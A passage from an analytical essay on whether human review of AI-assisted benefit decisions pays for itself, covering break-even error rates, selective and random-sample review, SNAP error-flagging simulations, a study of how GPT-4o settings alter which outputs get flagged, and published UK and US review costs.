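| Internal, inattentive | 30 | 20% | 1% | −29 | 11.9% | 495 |
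| Outside specialist, all cases | 150 | 90% | 0.5% | −69.50 | 8.8% | 98 |
| Outside specialist, 1,000 flagged cases | 150 | 90% | 0.5% | +383 | 8.8% | 234 |

The attentive internal reviewer brings the authority a total gain of 110,000. That gain disappears if review delays every decision by 11 days and each day costs the claimant only 1. Medical sign-off may have added roughly that much delay to US disability claims.

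The inattentive reviewer corrects 100 errors and spoils 95 correct assessments, so the authority spends 300,000 to have five fewer wrong decisions, or 60,000 for each. The importance of the decisions is not enough to justify this review, because it also increases the loss from each spoiled assessment. However large L is, the break-even rate cannot fall below f/(d + f), which is 4.8% for this reviewer and 1.6% for the attentive one.

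The specialist is the best reviewer and still loses money if she reads everything, because 95% of the files have nothing wrong with them.

### Reviewing only some of the cases

Selective review works well in the last row because the flagged cases include most of the errors. The authority sends the specialist 1,000 cases, 30% of which contain errors, so she sees 300 of the 500 errors and corrects 270 of them. This costs half as much as having the internal reviewer read all 10,000 files, and leaves fewer wrong decisions.

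The other 200 errors are among the 9,000 cases that nobody reviews. The error rate in these cases is 2.2%, below the break-even rate of every reviewer in the table, so by the formula, reviewing them would cost more than it saves. This result depends heavily on L. If a wrong decision cost more than about 8,400, it would be worth having the attentive internal reviewer read those 9,000 files as well.

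*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if an authority starts with the cases where it expects review to save most, each additional review saves no more than the one before. The proof uses the true probability that each assessment is wrong, but an authority has only an estimate, often from the same system that made the assessment. Anna's assessment had a confidence of 84%, and whether that would have sent it to a doctor depends on a threshold somebody chose.

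An authority that reviews only flagged cases also can't learn which errors its flags miss. It needs to review a random sample of unflagged cases too, preferably mixed in with the flagged ones so that reviewers can't tell them apart. If 1% of the unflagged assessments are wrong, a random sample of 299 has just under a 5% chance of containing no errors, so an authority that finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows. These sample sizes are enough only if the cases are independent and the reviewers miss nothing, so 299 claims from the same clinic would be much weaker evidence.

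In the worked example, a sample of 300 cases would contain about seven errors. At 150 per review, checking the sample would cost 45,000 and correct perhaps six of them, which is poor value for the corrections alone. The benefit is that reviewers can learn what kinds of errors the flags miss. They might find, for instance, that most of the seven people have illnesses that come and go.

### Finding errors in US food aid

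Chohlas-Wood's simulation compares ways of choosing cases to review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food aid scheme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits, which could cost some states over a billion dollars a year. Many states already use statistical models to pick claims for a second check before payment.

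Such a model can identify claims that are likely to contain an error, but it can't locate the error. A language model could compare the payslips with the figures a caseworker entered and flag a specific discrepancy. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a claim takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. It also assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and 80% of its flags are right.

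Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that threshold, risk scores alone 25, and the two combined 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone failed in Massachusetts because there were too few errors they could detect. A job that an applicant never mentioned leaves no trace in the file, so someone has to look for it without a flag.

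These results depend on assumptions about an unproven tool. In practice, experienced staff in one state took less than 5 minutes to check both earned and unearned income, which the simulation would count as 20 minutes of ordinary checking. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the times and success rates. But the calculation leaves out the cost of building the tool, the time spent correcting errors and the effect of delays on applicants. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make a correct payment wrong, so f is zero.

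### How settings change which cases reach a reviewer

Flags can change even if nobody changes the review rule. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight set-ups that an organisation could reasonably choose, which differed, for instance, in whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason before answering.

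The set-ups' accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. An office that compared only the accuracy figures would have thought the choice of set-up hardly mattered.

Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight, under which a person would review any output that scored below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs. For 10,000 cases, at 150 per specialist review, the total would range from 13,500 for 90 reviews to 615,000 for 4,100 reviews.

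| | Default set-up | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |

The default set-up's flags were informative, since the unflagged outputs were clearly more accurate than average. With step-by-step reasoning, almost every output scored close to 1, including those whose labels differed from the human ones. An authority that switched to step-by-step reasoning because it seemed more careful would have lost nearly all its review without anyone deciding to reduce it.

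Part of this may be a technical fault, because the score came from one position in the model's text, which could come before the final answer if the model reasoned first. The experiment shows that a score can stop measuring what a review rule depends on, but not that reasoning makes models overconfident. The study covered one model and one task, with no actual reviewers, and the task was much easier to define than Anna's capacity for work.

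Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight, but they don't consistently call for organisations to report how a change of settings affects which outputs people review. An authority could check this by running a few hundred old cases through the system after every change to the model or its instructions and comparing which cases it flags.

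### A second reviewer with the same blind spot

If the attentive internal reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors, a second, equally accurate reviewer might catch 24 of the remaining 40, for a total of 84. This assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which was already doubtful for two officers confirming the same face match.

Suppose 30 of the 100 errors take medical knowledge to detect, which neither reviewer has. Each reviewer still catches 60 errors, all among the 70 ordinary ones. The second reviewer then finds only about 9 of the 10 ordinary errors that the first missed, and none of the medical ones. A doctor who caught just half of the medical errors, and no others, would add 15.

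Even an independent second reviewer may not be worth paying for. After the attentive reviewer has checked the 10,000 cases, 295 decisions are wrong, an error rate of just under 3%. Her colleague's review breaks even at an error rate of 4.1%, so a second internal review of every case would lose about 14 per case. It makes more sense for the few cases where both the risk and the harm are high.

Using a second AI system as the reviewer raises the same difficulty. All eight of Yorke's set-ups agreed on the label for 908 of the questions, but 191 of those labels (21%) differed from the human coding. The human coders may have been wrong about some of them. But because the eight answers came from one model, they are closer to one opinion than to eight independent ones. An authority that treated agreement as proof would not send any of those 191 to a person for review.

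### Real prices

Published fees can replace some of the invented figures. The costs in the table come from UK and US authorities, and none of these costs is specific to reviewing AI assessments. PIP is Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit.

| Review | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| Internal review of a PIP decision, 2024–25 | £82 |
| Federal review of a US disability approval, 2024 | $168, or $207 with later appeals |
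| Health assessment by a UK contractor, 2019–20 | about £216 |
| Outside medical review in California workers' compensation | $375 |
| UK social security tribunal, 2021–22 | £1,091 |

The PIP figure comes from *Personal Independence Payment*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Stephen Timms (2025), and covers only frontline staff and local costs. The assessment figure is the £410 million cost of contractors' assessments, taken from the National Audit Office's *Transforming health assessments for disability benefits* (2023), divided by 1.9 million claims. The Californian fee comes from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Answers to frequently asked questions about Independent Medical Review (IMR)*.

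An authority that reviews cases selectively should not expect its costs to fall in proportion to the number of reviews. The tribunal's average cost per case was £571 in 2018–19, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Streetguide. Three years later the tribunal closed fewer than half as many cases, but its total costs had fallen by only 15%, so the average nearly doubled.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026) explains that PIP claimants usually have to ask for an internal review before they can appeal, which reduces the number of cases that reach the tribunal. At these prices, the review pays for itself if it prevents one appeal in 13. But an avoided appeal saves the same amount whether the review corrected the mistake or the claimant gave up, so the number of appeals avoided is a poor measure of the review's value.

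The most complete cost and savings figures come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024. Federal staff reviewed about 358,000 decisions in favour of claimants, nearly all of them new approvals. The reviews cost $74 million, including appeals. About 5,700 decisions changed, and the agency expects about 3,200 of those changes to survive appeal. It estimates lifetime savings of $919 million, or about $12 for every dollar spent.

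That is roughly $290,000 per lasting change, including the health insurance that comes with the benefits. At that value of L, review breaks even if it finds one lasting error in about 1,400 cases, and federal staff found one in 113.

The agency's figures also allow a rough estimate of f, which is otherwise hard to find. If every approval restored on appeal had been correct in the first place, federal staff would have wrongly changed about 0.7% of the decisions they reviewed. That is close to the invented figures, but it could be too high, because some claimants probably won with new evidence, or too low, because others whose approval was correct may never have appealed.

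Outside reviewers in California overturned 10.2% of the treatment refusals they examined in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026). At California's fee per review, the programme paid about $3,700 for each refusal it overturned, if each review covered one treatment. Injured workers or their representatives had disputed all of these refusals, so reviewing every refusal would probably find a smaller share of errors and cost more per correction.

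There seem to be no published values of d and f for officials who review AI assessments of benefit claims. The experiments give figures for radiologists and other doctors, and Nevada has published how long its referees' checks should take but not how many errors they catch. Unless an authority has measured d and f itself, it is guessing at the two numbers that matter most when it claims its review is worth the money.

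### Whether Anna's loss has a price

L is the most contested number in the formula, but part of it can be calculated by ordinary accounting. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) estimates that PIP decisions overturned on appeal in 2019–20 cost the department £23–29 million in administration, or roughly £390 to £490 each. As Robodebt showed, an error repeated across a caseload can also lead to compensation and legal costs that no single case would.

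Anna's own loss is harder to express in money, so analysts have tried other units. Understanding Society's *Wellbeing boost from disability benefits outweighs cost* (2025) reports that life satisfaction rises by an average of 0.79 points on a 10-point scale when people get disability benefits, and by about 1.1 points after four years. Measuring her wellbeing is better than leaving it out, but it still means treating a wrongful refusal as unhappiness that a large enough saving could outweigh.

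Many people would object that Anna has a right to a proper decision, and that the authority owes her one even when it costs more than it saves. An official who refuses her when no one has understood her illness has treated her badly, even if the refusal is correct. The formula leaves this out because it counts only wrong outcomes.

Pricing L can also push review away from the people who need it most. The federal reviews saved $14 per dollar on disability insurance but only about $3 on means-tested SSI claims, so an authority that ranked reviews by savings would check poor people's claims last. The $919 million comes from stopping benefits, and a review that found 3,200 wrongly refused people would appear in the same accounts as a large expense. Medicare's contractors face a similar incentive.

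An authority that refuses to put a price on a wrong decision still implies one when it decides whether to pay for review. If it turns down the attentive internal reviewer in the example, it acts as if a wrong decision costs less than about 1,460, the value of L at which her review breaks even. For a specialist who reads every file, the figure is about 3,730. Money spent on reviewing one group of claims also can't be spent on another group or on shortening the queue. US law accepts this up to a point, since courts applying the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test consider the government's costs. Coglianese and Lai argue that the tolerable number of errors depends on the task. In their view, a postal service could accept a few more missorted letters for a much cheaper system, but an inspector of offshore oil rigs could not make the same trade with safety risks.

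A legislature can limit critical errors and still take cost into account. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes hard limits for errors whose cost nobody can credibly estimate. The organisation sets a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, then chooses the cheapest review rule that stays within all the limits. If no rule does, it may not use the system without full human review.

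For benefits, one such limit could be that nobody loses their only income unless someone with the relevant medical training has read the original reports. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases were refusals of that kind, having a specialist review them all would cost 300,000, the same as an internal review of every file.
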